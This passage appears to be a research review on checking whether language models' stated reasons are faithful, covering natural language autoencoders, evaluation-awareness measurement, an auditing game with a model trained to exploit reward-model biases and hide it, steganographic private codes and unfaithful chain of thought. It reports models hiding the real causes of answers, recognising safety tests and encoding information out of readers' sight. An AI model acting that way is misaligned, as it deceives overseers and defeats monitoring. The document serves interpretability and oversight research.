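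Training doesn't work well if it starts from plain copies of the target model. The verbalizer has never been given an activation in place of a token, so it writes nonsense. The team therefore begins with a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 reads text snippets cut off at random points and guesses which four or five features a language model would be using to predict what comes next. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* gives the number of snippets as about 500,000. The verbalizer learns to produce these guesses from the target model's activations, and the reconstructor learns to compute the activations from the guesses.

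The warm start usually gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Claude never has access to the activations, so its guesses are only plausible accounts of what a model might be doing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues admit that their prompt "deliberately leads the witness" and that the guesses introduce unknown biases. The style of the guesses also persists through the rest of training.

The next stage uses reinforcement learning, which needs no examples of good descriptions. Each step works like this:

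1. The target model processes some text, and a program copies out activations.
2. The verbalizer writes descriptions of them. In the version for open models, it writes several for each activation.
3. The reconstructor turns each description into a list of numbers, and the program measures the squared error.
4. Training makes descriptions with small errors more likely and those with large errors less likely. It also adjusts the reconstructor to reduce its error on the same descriptions.

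For example, if three descriptions of one activation have errors of 0.08, 0.20 and 0.32, the verbalizer becomes more likely to write descriptions like the first and less likely to write ones like the last. A KL penalty also discourages large changes from how it wrote after the warm start.

Like the agreement terms in the previous section, this training rewards a match between two directions. It raised the FVE to between 0.6 and 0.8 for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The method takes a lot of compute, though. Reinforcement learning for the open model Gemma-3-27B took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors, and the team considers it impractical to describe every token of a text longer than about 10,000 tokens.

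### Comparing a description with stated reasons

The verbalizer writes the description, so it is separate from the reasons the target model states. If the target model copies an answer from a hint and then writes a derivation that omits the hint, an accurate description would still mention it.

To compare a model's written working with descriptions of its activations, an auditor could have the model show its working as it answers a question, then generate descriptions at many tokens along the way. If the descriptions keep mentioning something that the working leaves out, the auditor could weaken it in the activations and see whether the answer changes. This test matters because either text may be wrong. Agreement wouldn't show that they are right, since both may simply repeat the prompt.

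One of Anthropic's case studies follows most of this procedure. A user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a line of code that rewarded even ones. Claude almost always replied with an even number and never mentioned the reward, although the descriptions did. The team then edited the descriptions to say that even numbers were penalised, ran the original and edited versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the results to Claude's activation at a single token. Claude became much more likely to write an odd number, and a random change of the same kind had less effect.

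This is good evidence that something in that activation influenced the choice. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues go further and say that the description captured Claude's belief about the situation. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that the added numbers carry the content of the edit, so Claude may have responded as it would to a prompt saying that even numbers are penalised. The effect was also fragile, and the team could not reproduce the original behaviour through Anthropic's public service.

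In another case, Claude had to use a calculation tool that was rigged to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy or where its answer came from. The descriptions suggested that it had already worked out 491 and was relying on that. The team checked this hypothesis with an attribution graph, which estimates how much different internal features contribute to an output, and the graph supported it.

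In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested the comparison more systematically. They gave 31 multiple-choice questions in a row to the open model Qwen3-8B. A black square marked the correct option in the first 30 and a wrong option in the last. When the model got the last question wrong, they removed the misleading square and asked again. If the answer changed, the square had influenced it. Another language model then read a description of the activation at the last square and judged whether the square had influenced the answer.

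The judgements improved over the first 100 steps of reinforcement learning but not over the next 400, and none of Bazzani and Mossing's improvements to the method helped much. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt. They also cite work by Karvonen and colleagues in which several ways of reading activations, including these autoencoders, were no better than reading the transcript at predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. This is a serious limitation for anyone who wants to check a model's stated reasons, because they need to know whether the answer would have been different without the hint.

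A method designed for this may do better. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) described in words how ideas emerge and move between layers as a model writes out its reasoning, then trained a classifier to recognise unfaithful reasoning from those descriptions. They report a 28.4% gain in balanced accuracy over a language model acting as judge, and an average improvement of 16.0% over classifiers that read activations directly. The method is not a reverse check, because it doesn't rebuild the activations from the words.

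### Anthropic's tests

Nobody has a complete list of what an activation contains, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether descriptions included particular facts they expected the activation to contain. Scores on all five tests rose during training, though sometimes only slightly. For example, the autoencoder for Opus 4.6 went from 83% to 86% on a classification test. The team notes that a language model given the full text would probably do well on all five, so the tests are better for tracking progress than for showing that the method is needed.

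Anthropic has mainly used the descriptions to look for evaluation awareness, which is when a model recognises that it is in a safety test. A model that recognises this may behave better than it would in real use. In one test, Claude learns that an engineer is about to replace it and that he is having an affair. Opus 4.6 chose not to blackmail him. In one transcript, its written reasoning contained no suspicion of a test, but a description from the same transcript read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

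To measure this, the team took 50 random tokens from each transcript and flagged the transcript if any of their descriptions referred to a test. Anthropic reports a rate of 16% for a test of destructive behaviour in coding, 26% for problems from SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, and below 1% for real conversations. The rate exceeded 5% in 10 of the 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 Claude never mentioned being tested.

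These rates depend heavily on how many tokens the team sampled. If the 50 descriptions were independent, references to testing in only about 0.6% of descriptions would be enough to flag 26% of transcripts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say the rates are useful for comparing one evaluation with another, but not for estimating how strongly Claude suspected a test. In the blackmail evaluation, the descriptions revealed awareness of being tested less often than Claude's own written reasoning did.

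As expected, rewriting the prompts to be more realistic lowered the measured awareness or left it unchanged in all 11 evaluations tested, and adjusting Claude's activations toward or away from awareness raised or lowered it accordingly. Šekrst and Geld reply that something else in the activation, such as a record of how artificial the prompt is, would respond in the same way. The results show that the descriptions reflect a real difference between tests and ordinary use, but not that Claude has a belief about it.

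The last of the main tests was an auditing game. Researchers had trained a version of Haiku 3.5 on invented documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, which score answers during training. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so. For example, it added chocolate to recipes. An automated auditor won if it found the motive behind such habits.

Without access to the training data, auditors that could use the autoencoder won 12 to 15% of the time, and auditors with other tools won less than 3%. When auditors could search the collection that contained the invented documents, the autoencoder gave no benefit, because searching for "reward model" found the documents almost immediately.

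Autoencoders trained at a later layer described individual biases but didn't mention reward models. Because the verbalizer was a copy of the altered model, it had indirectly learned from the same documents, and some of what it wrote could have come from its own parameters instead of the activation.

### Invented details

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the descriptions contain false claims about the input at "a substantial rate", which stays roughly flat during training. For example, a description of a text about Korean historical records named a source, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the text didn't mention. Claims were more often right when they concerned the general theme rather than details, and when they recurred at neighbouring tokens rather than appearing once. The team therefore recommends reading the descriptions for themes and checking important findings in other ways.

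The method's scoring may encourage some of these inventions. Activations for texts about different Korean kings are probably similar, so a description that names the wrong king could produce a reconstruction closer to the original activation, and therefore get a better score, than a true but vague description such as "a text about history".

The team's measurements fit this explanation. When they deleted single claims from descriptions, removing a true claim worsened the reconstruction more than removing a false one. Among false claims, removing one related to the text worsened it more than removing an unrelated one. Both trends were noisy.

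*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* tested how much one false claim worsens the reconstruction, using an autoencoder that others had released for Qwen2.5-7B. A language model altered single claims in the descriptions, for example changing "trademark" to "copyright". The reconstructor then rebuilt the activation from each altered description, and a program compared the result with the real activation. The original description gave a closer match than the altered one only 60.2% of the time, where chance is 50%. The test used just 35 conversations, so this difference could be due to chance. When the alternative was a description of a different conversation, the original gave the closer match in all 320 comparisons.

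The reconstructor was more sensitive to wording than to whether a claim was true. Changing one claim increased the angle between the reconstruction and the real activation by an average of 0.06 degrees, while lightly rewording a description without changing its meaning increased it by 1.78 degrees.

This experiment covered only claims about the conversation, which anyone can check by reading it. Claims about what the model intends are much harder to check, and their accuracy could be higher or lower.

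### How a private code can develop

The loss doesn't require the description to make sense to a person, so the verbalizer and reconstructor could score well using a private code that looks like gibberish.

A rough calculation shows how much room an explanation has for a code. If the verbalizer could choose freely among 100,000 tokens, each token would carry about 16.6 bits of information (log₂ 100,000). Recording whether each of the 3,584 numbers in an activation is above or below its average takes 3,584 bits, which would fit into 216 tokens. If the numbers follow a bell curve, that information alone is enough for an FVE of 2/π, or about 0.64. This is within the range of the Claude autoencoders, even though the text would mean nothing to a reader. Training might never find such a code, but the loss would not penalize it.

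Researchers have seen private codes develop in other systems. In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (2017), Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler studied two image networks trained together. One turned aerial photographs into street maps, and the other did the reverse. Training penalised the pair when a photograph converted to a map and back differed from the original. In one case, a pattern of dark spots on a roof was missing from the map but reappeared in the reconstructed photograph. The first network had encoded the details in the map as barely visible variations. Adding a little noise to the map made the reconstruction much worse.

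Steganography is the practice of hiding a message inside something that looks innocent. The maps looked innocent because another part of the training rewarded realistic maps, but they still contained a hidden code. The KL penalty in Anthropic's method similarly keeps the descriptions readable, but it doesn't guarantee that the reconstructor uses their readable meaning.

An explanation in ordinary text can also carry a hidden code. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019), by Yu, Chang and colleagues, is about classifiers with two cooperating parts. A selector picks out a few words from a product review as the reasons for its rating, and a predictor uses only those words to predict the rating. The system could succeed by selecting a comma from every good review and a full stop from every bad one. The predictions would be accurate, but the selected text would not explain the ratings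 to a reader.

To fix this, Yu and colleagues trained an opposing model to predict the rating from the words the selector leaves out. If the selector picks only a comma, the opposing model still has all the informative words and predicts the rating well, so training penalises the selector. Anthropic's autoencoders have no comparable opponent.

In Anthropic's early experiments without a warm start, some runs degenerated into garbled text while the FVE went up. This was one reason the team introduced the warm start. The team has not seen it happen since, but thinks enough further training would probably lead to a code.

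### Rewording the descriptions

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their finished autoencoders for a private code by altering the descriptions and running them through the reconstructor again. If the reconstructor relied on a code that depended on particular words or their order, the FVE should drop sharply. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French caused only small drops, which didn't grow during training.

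Removing contradictions from the descriptions did lower the FVE substantially, as did summarising the descriptions in two or three sentences, and the drops may have grown late in training. The team says this is to be expected because both changes remove information. That is reasonable for the summaries, but a human reader would discount at least one of two contradictory claims, while the reconstructor evidently gets something useful from the contradictory material.

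*On the Monitorability* ran a similar test with a rewriter that had not been trained with the autoencoder. It measured how far rewording an explanation moved the reconstruction, as a percentage of the distance between that reconstruction and one for a different conversation. Over 60 conversations, the median was 2.1% for rewording and 15.2% for shuffling the words. The author had predicted a large effect from rewording but concluded that the autoencoder had almost no private vocabulary. However, 5% of the rewordings moved the reconstruction by more than 25%, even though a language model judged that they kept the meaning, and nothing in the text shows which rewordings will do this. The rewriter was built on the same base model as the verbalizer, so it may have shared some of the verbalizer's habits.

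A rewording test changes the words of an explanation but keeps its claims, so it can't detect a code carried by the claims themselves. Suppose the verbalizer mentions a white jacket whenever the text is a children's poem. A reader would take the jacket for another invented detail, but the reconstructor could use it to recognise a poem. It could still do so if a paraphrase changed the jacket to a pale coat, or a French translation changed it to *une veste blanche*.

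An experiment by Zhang and Turner, which *On the Monitorability* describes, suggests that this is a real possibility. They trained two autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B, one with an ordinary warm start and the other with a warm start on implausible claims:

| Warm start | FVE after training | Claims judged plausible after training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 7.6% |
| Implausible claims | 0.68 | 0.7% |

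The second autoencoder recovered the activations almost as well with about a tenth as many plausible claims, so claims can evidently carry the information the reconstructor needs without being plausible. Even with the ordinary warm start, the share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during reinforcement learning. Plausibility was judged by a language model of uncertain reliability, but errors in its judgments alone are unlikely to explain differences this large.

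An independent reconstructor, like the one in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, could help expose such a code. *On the Monitorability* also reports that Anurin tried something similar, giving descriptions from one model's verbalizer to a different model's reconstructor. The descriptions still worked, but reconstruction quality fell by the equivalent of 20 to 60% of the gain from reinforcement learning. Some of this loss may come from private conventions and some from real differences between the models. Anurin attributes much of the reconstruction quality to "common-sense summaries of the preceding prompt", which would make sense to any reader but reveal little about the model.

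### Improvements and extensions

Bazzani and Mossing also found evidence that the descriptions can contain more information than a model gives when asked. They had Qwen3-8B guess the age group of a blog's author, the historical period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. For almost all of their 32 phrasings of the questions, it guessed more accurately from descriptions of its activations than from the text itself. The text still contained the information, since Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, was far more accurate than Qwen3-8B from the text alone.

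They then tried to improve the method by giving the verbalizer activations from 28 layers instead of one, along with a summary of the activations at earlier tokens. For the last 50 steps of training, they also rewarded true claims and penalised false ones, using a language model as a judge to check the claims against the text. The descriptions became substantially more accurate about the text, with little loss on most other tests. When the researchers applied this reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges. The verbalizer could avoid the penalty by making fewer claims. The reward also doesn't directly improve claims about the model's own processing, because the judge can't check those against the text.

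Longer training sometimes made the descriptions less useful. Results on all the tests Bazzani and Mossing tracked improved over the first 100 steps. After that, the reconstructions kept improving, but the descriptions became worse at revealing a book's period and at naming a method the model could have used to solve a math problem without writing out the steps. The verbalizer may have replaced information an auditor would want with information that was more helpful for recovering the numbers.

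Other researchers have applied existing autoencoders to altered models, which would save an auditor from training a new one for each model. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that the autoencoders lose little FVE on lightly fine-tuned versions of the original model. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used 12 models that had learned to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. The descriptions named the word at 14 to 27% of positions. The verbalizer can't have copied the word from the model's responses, though it might sometimes have worked it out from the hints.

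All these autoencoders describe a state at one point, or a few nearby points, in a calculation. But whether stated reasons are faithful depends on the calculation itself. Hao's *Describing the computation performed in a stack of transformer layers* proposes a tool for describing that calculation, called a natural language transcoder. It takes the difference between the activations that enter a stack of layers and those that leave it. A verbalizer describes this difference in words, and a reconstructor tries to recover the difference from the description.

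Hao's first experiment covered all 24 layers of a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. The FVE rose from 0.119 after the warm start to 0.503 after reinforcement learning. Hao then checked 100 descriptions to see whether the prediction about the model's next token was plausible in context and whether the claims about which tokens had become more or less likely were correct.

| | Token claims correct | Token claims wrong |
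|---|---|---|
| Plausible prediction | 20 | 28 |
| Implausible prediction | 28 | 24 |

Only 20 descriptions passed both checks. The token claims were correct in 42% of the descriptions with a plausible prediction and 54% of those with an implausible one. In this small sample, a plausible prediction did not indicate that the rest of the description was accurate.

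## Whether agreement shows that the stated reasons are the real ones

The case for treating agreement as a sign of faithfulness has two premises:

1. If the stated reasons are the real ones, they will fit in both directions.
2. If the model invented them, they will usually fail to fit in at least one direction.

Neither premise has to hold every time. A pass is stronger evidence that an explanation is faithful the more often faithful explanations pass the check compared with unfaithful ones. In an invented example, half of a model's explanations are faithful, and 95% of those pass. If 40% of the unfaithful ones also pass, then a pass raises the probability that an explanation is faithful from 50% to 70%. If 90% of the unfaithful ones pass, the probability rises only to 51%.

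*Cycle-Consistent Neural Explanation of Formal Verification Certificates* (2026) makes a much stronger claim for reverse checking. One network explains a certificate, which is a formal record of a check on a system, and a second network rebuilds the certificate from the explanation. The paper claims that this enforces soundness "by construction", because anything the first network invents will reappear in the rebuilt certificate, where a program can detect it. A private code between the networks could still let the second one ignore the invention. More importantly, the program can compare the rebuilt certificate with the original, but nobody has an original record of a model's reasons for an answer. A reverse check of those reasons has only the question, the stated reasons and the answer to work with.

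The first premise has exceptions. Suppose a model labels a hotel review as fake because "fake" was the first option on the list. "I picked the first option" would be a faithful explanation, but it wouldn't support the label, and nobody could rebuild the review from it. Exact models can also disagree about reasons when the reasons affect the answer, as in the variational example. So a failed check doesn't prove that an explanation is unfaithful.

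The second premise is the weaker one. Let x be the question, e the stated reasons and y the answer. There are two ways to calculate the probability that a model produces both e and y:

p(e | x) × p(y | x, e) = p(y | x) × p(e | x, y)

On the left, the reasons come first and the answer follows from them, while the right side reverses the order. Both sides are ways of calculating p(e, y | x), the probability of this pair of texts given the question, so the order does not distinguish reasoning from rationalisation. The equation holds for any coherent model, meaning one whose probabilities all come from a single joint distribution, whatever caused its answers. A violation means that a probability is wrong, but like agreement on whole texts, it does not show where the answer came from.

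### A note that fixes the answer

In a hypothetical case, a model reads two job applications and recommends one candidate. Candidate A has more experience and candidate B has better exam results. The prompt also contains a note naming the manager's favourite, who is A in half the runs and B in the rest. The model always recommends the favourite. It cites experience when it recommends A and exam results when it recommends B, and never mentions the note.

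An auditor has the applications, x, but not the note. For a recommendation of A, the two directions give:

forward: p(experience | x) × p(A | x, experience) = 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

backward: p(A | x) × p(experience | x, A) = 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

The figures for B are the same. A mismatched pair, such as recommending B for experience, has a probability of 0 in both directions. The two directions agree perfectly, even though the stated reasons had no influence on the recommendation. Adding the note to x doesn't help, because all the probabilities become 0 or 1 and the two directions still agree.

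Suppose a second model ignores the note. It picks experience or exam results at random as its criterion, then recommends whichever candidate is better by that criterion. Its stated reasons are the real ones, but it gives the same reasons and recommendations as the first model, equally often. A check that uses only the applications, the reasons and the recommendation therefore can't distinguish the two models.

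A third model uses the note to pick the criterion and then applies that criterion. Its stated reason did lead to the recommendation but leaves out why the model used that criterion.

The three models respond differently when someone changes something. The table starts from a transcript that recommends A for experience:

| What the model does | Replace experience with exam results in the reasons | Change the note from A to B |
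|---|---|---|
| Takes the recommendation from the note | Still A | Switches to B |
| Picks a criterion at random | Switches to B | Still A |
| Takes the criterion from the note | Switches to B | Switches to B |

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes three requirements for faithful reasoning. The reasoning has to contain enough information to give the answer, it has to include everything in the prompt that bears on the answer, and the model has to use it to reach the answer. Judging by its transcripts alone, the first hiring model meets the first two requirements. Once an auditor knows the stated reason, the note doesn't help predict the recommendation. The model fails only the third requirement, and the transcripts don't show that failure.

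In *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026) describe a multiple-choice mathematics problem that Llama-3.1-8B answered with E when given no hint. When the prompt hinted at the correct answer, B, the model wrote a coherent derivation of B that never mentioned the hint. They found nothing in the text of the derivation to distinguish it from genuine reasoning.

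There is also some evidence for the third kind of model. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) put a sentence such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C" before each question and studied cases where the model switched to the professor's answer. It argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. According to Angdembay and colleagues, this work showed that an unmentioned hint can still affect the answer through the written reasoning. Leaving out the hint is therefore a serious flaw, but it doesn't prove that the rest of the reasoning had no effect on the answer.

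### Recovering the note from the explanation

A good reply to the hiring example is that the auditor could train the backward model on the hiring model's transcripts, including the full prompts and their notes. In the first model's transcripts, an argument from experience always goes with a note that names A. A backward model that had learned this could read a new argument from experience and rebuild a prompt containing the note, which would reveal a cause that the explanation left out.

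A backward model trained on ordinary text couldn't do this. Most people who argue for the more experienced candidate haven't just read a note from the manager, so the model would probably reconstruct two applications without a note. The same is true of an ordinary chat model prompted to reconstruct the question, as in RCoT.

Even with the right training data, the backward model can recover the note only as far as the explanation varies with it. Suppose the note sways the hiring model one time in five, and the model otherwise chooses at random. The recommendation then matches the note 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60% of the time. Given an explanation that argues for A based on experience, the best backward model would assign a probability of 0.6 to a note favoring A, hardly better than a guess. The pattern might show up only across many transcripts. If every prompt contained the same note, the backward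 model would learn to write it whatever the explanation, so finding it in a reconstruction would be uninformative.

Recovering the note also doesn't show that it influenced the recommendation. Suppose the manager's note always names the stronger candidate, and the hiring model ignores the note but also recommends the stronger candidate. Recommendations of A would still coincide with notes naming A, so the backward model would learn to reconstruct the notes. To find out whether the note had any influence, the auditor has to change only the note and see whether the recommendation changes.

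The reverse check is still useful, though. A long prompt contains far too many details to change one at a time, and a backward model could help identify which ones to try first.

### Tests that change the prompt or the reasons

Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that a model can take an answer from a superficial cue in the prompt and then use its chain of thought to rationalise it, according to *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024). In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues kept the question the same and changed the model's reasoning. They cut it short, or inserted a mistake and had the model continue from there. If the answer stays the same, the model may not have needed the reasoning. They concluded that chain of thought isn't always faithful but is more faithful under some conditions than others.

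*Walk the Talk?* (2025), by Katie Matton and colleagues at MIT and Microsoft, compares what a language model's explanations present as important with what actually changes its answers. A second model lists the main concepts in a question, such as a candidate's age, gender and skills, and writes new versions of the question with one concept changed. The team then measures how much each change affects the first model's answers and how often its explanations imply that the concept mattered. The explanations are considered more faithful when these two measures match more closely.

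MIT CSAIL's *When AIs explain themselves, how can we tell if they're lying?* describes a real case similar to the hiring example. GPT-3.5 rated female candidates for a nursing job higher than male ones, even when the researchers swapped the genders, but its explanations mentioned only age, skills and traits. Tests of GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also found medical explanations that left out evidence with a large effect on the answer. The method's second model occasionally makes mistakes, and the method can underestimate the effect of a concept that usually occurs together with another.

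Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, directly measured how far agreement can mislead. They chose tasks in which a fixed rule turns the model's stated reasons into a decision. For example, a model that grades a chemistry answer first marks each item on a checklist as true or false, and the score follows from the marks. The team checked whether the model's decision matched its own stated reasons, then edited the reasons and asked for a new decision. The table gives averages over 12 models, calculated from the paper's results:

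| Task | Decision matched the stated reasons | Decision matched both before and after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Grading chemistry answers | 63% | 46% |
| Checking factual claims | 70% | 46% |
| Checking statements against a table | 29% | 22% |
| Predicting a program's output | 46% | 23% |

The largest model, Qwen3-235B, shows the problem most clearly. When it predicted a program's output, its answer matched its written trace of the variables 74% of the time. After the team changed a value in the trace, its answer matched the new trace only 17% of the time, presumably because it could work out the output from the program itself.

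These figures probably overstate how often models disregard their stated reasons. Most of the problem disappeared when an external tool calculated the decision from those reasons, so some of the failures must have been mistakes in applying the rule. A model may also rely on its trace until it detects that the trace contradicts the program, so ignoring an edited trace doesn't prove that the original played no part.

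Small models trained from scratch show how the same text can come from different processes. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* trained such models on chains like 2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96, in which numbers wrap around at 97. If every chain in the training data is correct, a model can reproduce the data by computing the last number from either the first expression or the second. The models learned to use the second, which the paper attributes to their preferring the simpler rule. When the middle steps in the training data contained enough random errors, the models learned to skip them. Beyond that point their chains also became less consistent, so in this case inconsistency would have been a warning that the models were skipping steps.

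Tests that change the stated reasons can also mislead. One common measure deletes the steps of a solution one at a time and records how much the probability of the answer changes, assuming that a faithful solution needs its steps. Angdembay and colleagues compared this measure with people's judgments of whether solutions were faithful. It scored 0.349, where 0.5 is chance, so it tended to rank unfaithful solutions above faithful ones. They attribute this to the fact that a model that can solve the problem can fill in a missing step, while a model that is rationalising depends on the text in front of it. People can't observe a model's process, so their labels may be wrong, but the reversal also appeared in hinted transcripts that the team had labelled by intervention.

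*Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* reports a broader objection from Parcalabescu and Frank, that existing tests measure whether a model's output is consistent rather than how the model works internally. This is true of tests that change only text. But if swapping a candidate's gender changes the rating, an auditor can tell that gender had an effect without knowing how the model produced it.

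### Whether the reasons support the prediction

Several methods measure how well an explanation supports an answer, without the intervention. *A Necessary Step toward Faithfulness* (Zhao and Daumé, 2025) addresses explanations that would support the opposite answer equally well. In its example, GPT-4 used a hotel review's positive language to justify calling the review genuine, and also to justify calling it fake.

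Their measure, prediction-explanation consistency, uses an older idea called the weight of evidence. For a question x with two possible answers, the score of an explanation e for the answer y is

C(e) = log [ p(e | x, y) / p(e | x, not y) ]

This asks how much more likely the model is to write the explanation when it has given the answer y than when it has given the other one. If the same explanation is equally likely in both cases, the score is 0. For a coherent model, Bayes' theorem gives the same number in the forward direction:

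C(e) = log [ p(y | x, e) / p(not y | x, e) ] − log [ p(y | x) / p(not y | x) ]

The forward version of the score measures how much reading the explanation raises the odds of the answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives "fake" a probability of 0.8 before it reads the explanation, which is odds of 4 to 1. If the probability rises to 0.9, the odds become 9 to 1 and the score is log(9/4), or 0.81 with natural logarithms. If it falls to 0.6, the odds become 1.5 to 1 and the score is −0.98, even though "fake" is still the more probable answer. Zhao and Daumé used the forward version in their experiments because a model estimates the probability of a one-word answer more reliably than that of a whole explanation.

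The paper tested three models on hotel and product reviews, after training each to detect fake ones. Most explanations scored below 0, meaning they made the model less confident in the answer they were supposed to support. The share was 85.6% for Mistral, 75.4% for Llama-2 and 61.7% for Yi-1.5, which the paper sums up as "more than 62%".

Some of this could be an artefact. The models had learned to label a review on its own, and adding any text after it might have lowered their confidence. Scores also depended on the prompt's wording. When the researchers compared rankings of explanations under different wordings, the confidence intervals for the correlations ran from 0.21 to 0.60.

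Zhao and Daumé used direct preference optimisation to improve the scores. They sampled up to 80 explanations for each review and trained each model to prefer the highest-scoring explanations to the lowest-scoring. Average scores rose by 1.8 to 6.6 points, although Mistral's average for hotel reviews stayed below 0.

They then tested whether the new explanations were more faithful, using a student model as a stand-in for a direct measurement. The student learned from 10 or 20 of the original model's answers, with or without explanations, and then had to predict the model's answers to new reviews without any explanations to help it. The figures are F1 scores, a measure of accuracy that runs to 100:

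| Reviews | Model | Answers only | With original explanations | With optimised explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels | Mistral | 55.5 | 66.2 | 69.8 |
| | Llama-2 | 59.6 | 58.3 | 63.4 |
| | Yi-1.5 | 63.0 | 66.0 | 70.9 |
| Products | Mistral | 83.2 | 85.2 | 86.7 |
| | Llama-2 | 88.6 | 89.2 | 91.6 |
| | Yi-1.5 | 67.8 | 75.5 | 85.2 |

The optimised explanations helped the student predict the original models' answers in all six comparisons. But those models scored 93 or 94 at detecting fake reviews, so an explanation that helped the student spot fakes would also help it predict their answers, even if it did not describe how the models reached them. The improvement is therefore weak evidence of faithfulness.

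The paper calls consistency a necessary but not sufficient step, and the hiring example shows why. The first model's mention of experience raises the probability of A from 0.5 to 1, so a reason that had no influence gets the highest possible score.

Santano (2026), in *Reasoning Consistency Scanning*, draws the same distinction. Her scanner, built on Claude Opus 4.6, reads existing transcripts of safety tests and flags those in which the answer doesn't follow from the reasoning. In one, Gemini 3.1 Pro had to say which stage of its development a text probably came from. Its reasoning ended up favouring an evaluation, but it answered "pretraining". Across three models, the scanner flagged 0 to 26% of transcripts, depending on the model and the test. Some of these are not contradictions, because the scanner also flags missing or very thin reasoning. Gemini provides only a summary of its reasoning,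 so its full reasoning may have been better.

The scanner's advantage is that it works on old transcripts, where it is too late to change the prompt.

Training for consistency can leave explanations wrong even when the measured agreement is nearly perfect. In *Decodable but Not Faithful*, Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026) had a model write reasoning that included claims a program could check. They trained a small network to predict the program's verdicts from the model's internal states as the model wrote. In a test on code, agreement between the predictions and the verdicts reached 98.6% and the checkable claims were correct, but the fluent prose around them described unrelated algorithms. Ananthula and Kumarappan conclude that such training is useful for diagnosis but not enough to make reasoning faithful.

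### Training explanations on the results of interventions

An alternative is to train a model on what changes its answers, which *Position* (2026) recommends for chain of thought. If the reasoning presents some factor as decisive, one can change that factor in the prompt and check whether the model's behaviour changes as the reasoning implies. *RFEval* (2026) likewise counts reasoning as faithful only if it is consistent and influences the answer.

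In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) hid each word of a text in turn, found the one whose removal most reduced the probability of the model's answer, and trained the model to name that word. They counted an explanation as faithful if hiding the word the model named changed its answer. When the larger of two models classified the sentiment of short texts, training raised the share of faithful explanations from 14.0% to 25.5%. This training also improved most of the other results, while training on correct answers to the tasks mostly didn't. The shares are still low, but the test is strict. In a text with two angry words, hiding one may not change the answer even if both influenced it.

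In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer questions such as "If the hint were removed, how would your answer change?" They got the correct replies by removing the hint and running the model again. But training a model to explain itself also changes how it behaves, so the model might learn to describe its old behaviour instead of its current one.

When the team also penalised large changes in behaviour, the explanations fitted the trained model better than they fitted the original model that had supplied the training examples. The team calls this introspective coupling. When the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, Qwen3-8B's explanation matched the new behaviour 79% of the time for hints in multiple-choice questions, 82% for judgments of people's moral dilemmas, and 63% for refusals of requests. Without the penalty, the explanations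 fitted the old behaviour better.

Two further results suggest that the model was using information about itself. When the team copied activations between pairs of prompts, changes that affected the answer also tended to affect the explanation. The correlation was 0.89, compared with 0.53 for the version trained without the penalty. The team also taught a model to answer nonsense questions without training it to explain those answers, and it still correctly predicted the effect of removing the hint 90.5% of the time.

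A model's correct prediction of how its answer would change without a hint is better evidence of faithfulness than agreement between the two directions, because the prediction can be checked by removing the hint. But the question names the hint, so an auditor must already suspect it. Guo and colleagues also trained each model on only one kind of task, and the models gave one-sentence predictions rather than full reasons. It is not yet known whether the same training would make a chain of thought more faithful.

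### Testing a reverse check against known causes

The obvious experiment is to run a reverse check on answers whose causes are known. Four searches of research preprints found no such experiment. They didn't cover online forums or work on recovering prompts from a model's output, so one may exist.

The closest test to this one is the input reconstruction test in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (2023). It builds a new input from the reasons in an explanation and gives it to the model. If the prediction changes, the test classes the explanation as unfaithful. The test assumes that faithful reasons should be enough to produce the same prediction again, as *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) explains. But reasons can be enough to produce a prediction even if the model didn't originally use them. For example, the first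 hiring model might well recommend A when a new prompt contains only A's greater experience and no note, but that wouldn't show that it relied on experience in its earlier recommendation.

The materials for a proper test already exist. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) uses models edited so that researchers know which of two explanations is faithful, and counts how often a measure gives that one the higher score. Angdembay and colleagues report that, in this work, well-known measures often did no better than chance. Their own collection includes 898 transcripts in which a hint changed the answer and 2,379 genuine ones. They warn against building such a test by telling models to answer first and make up reasons afterwards, because detectors trained on those transcripts did not recognise the unfaithful reasoning that people had labelled.

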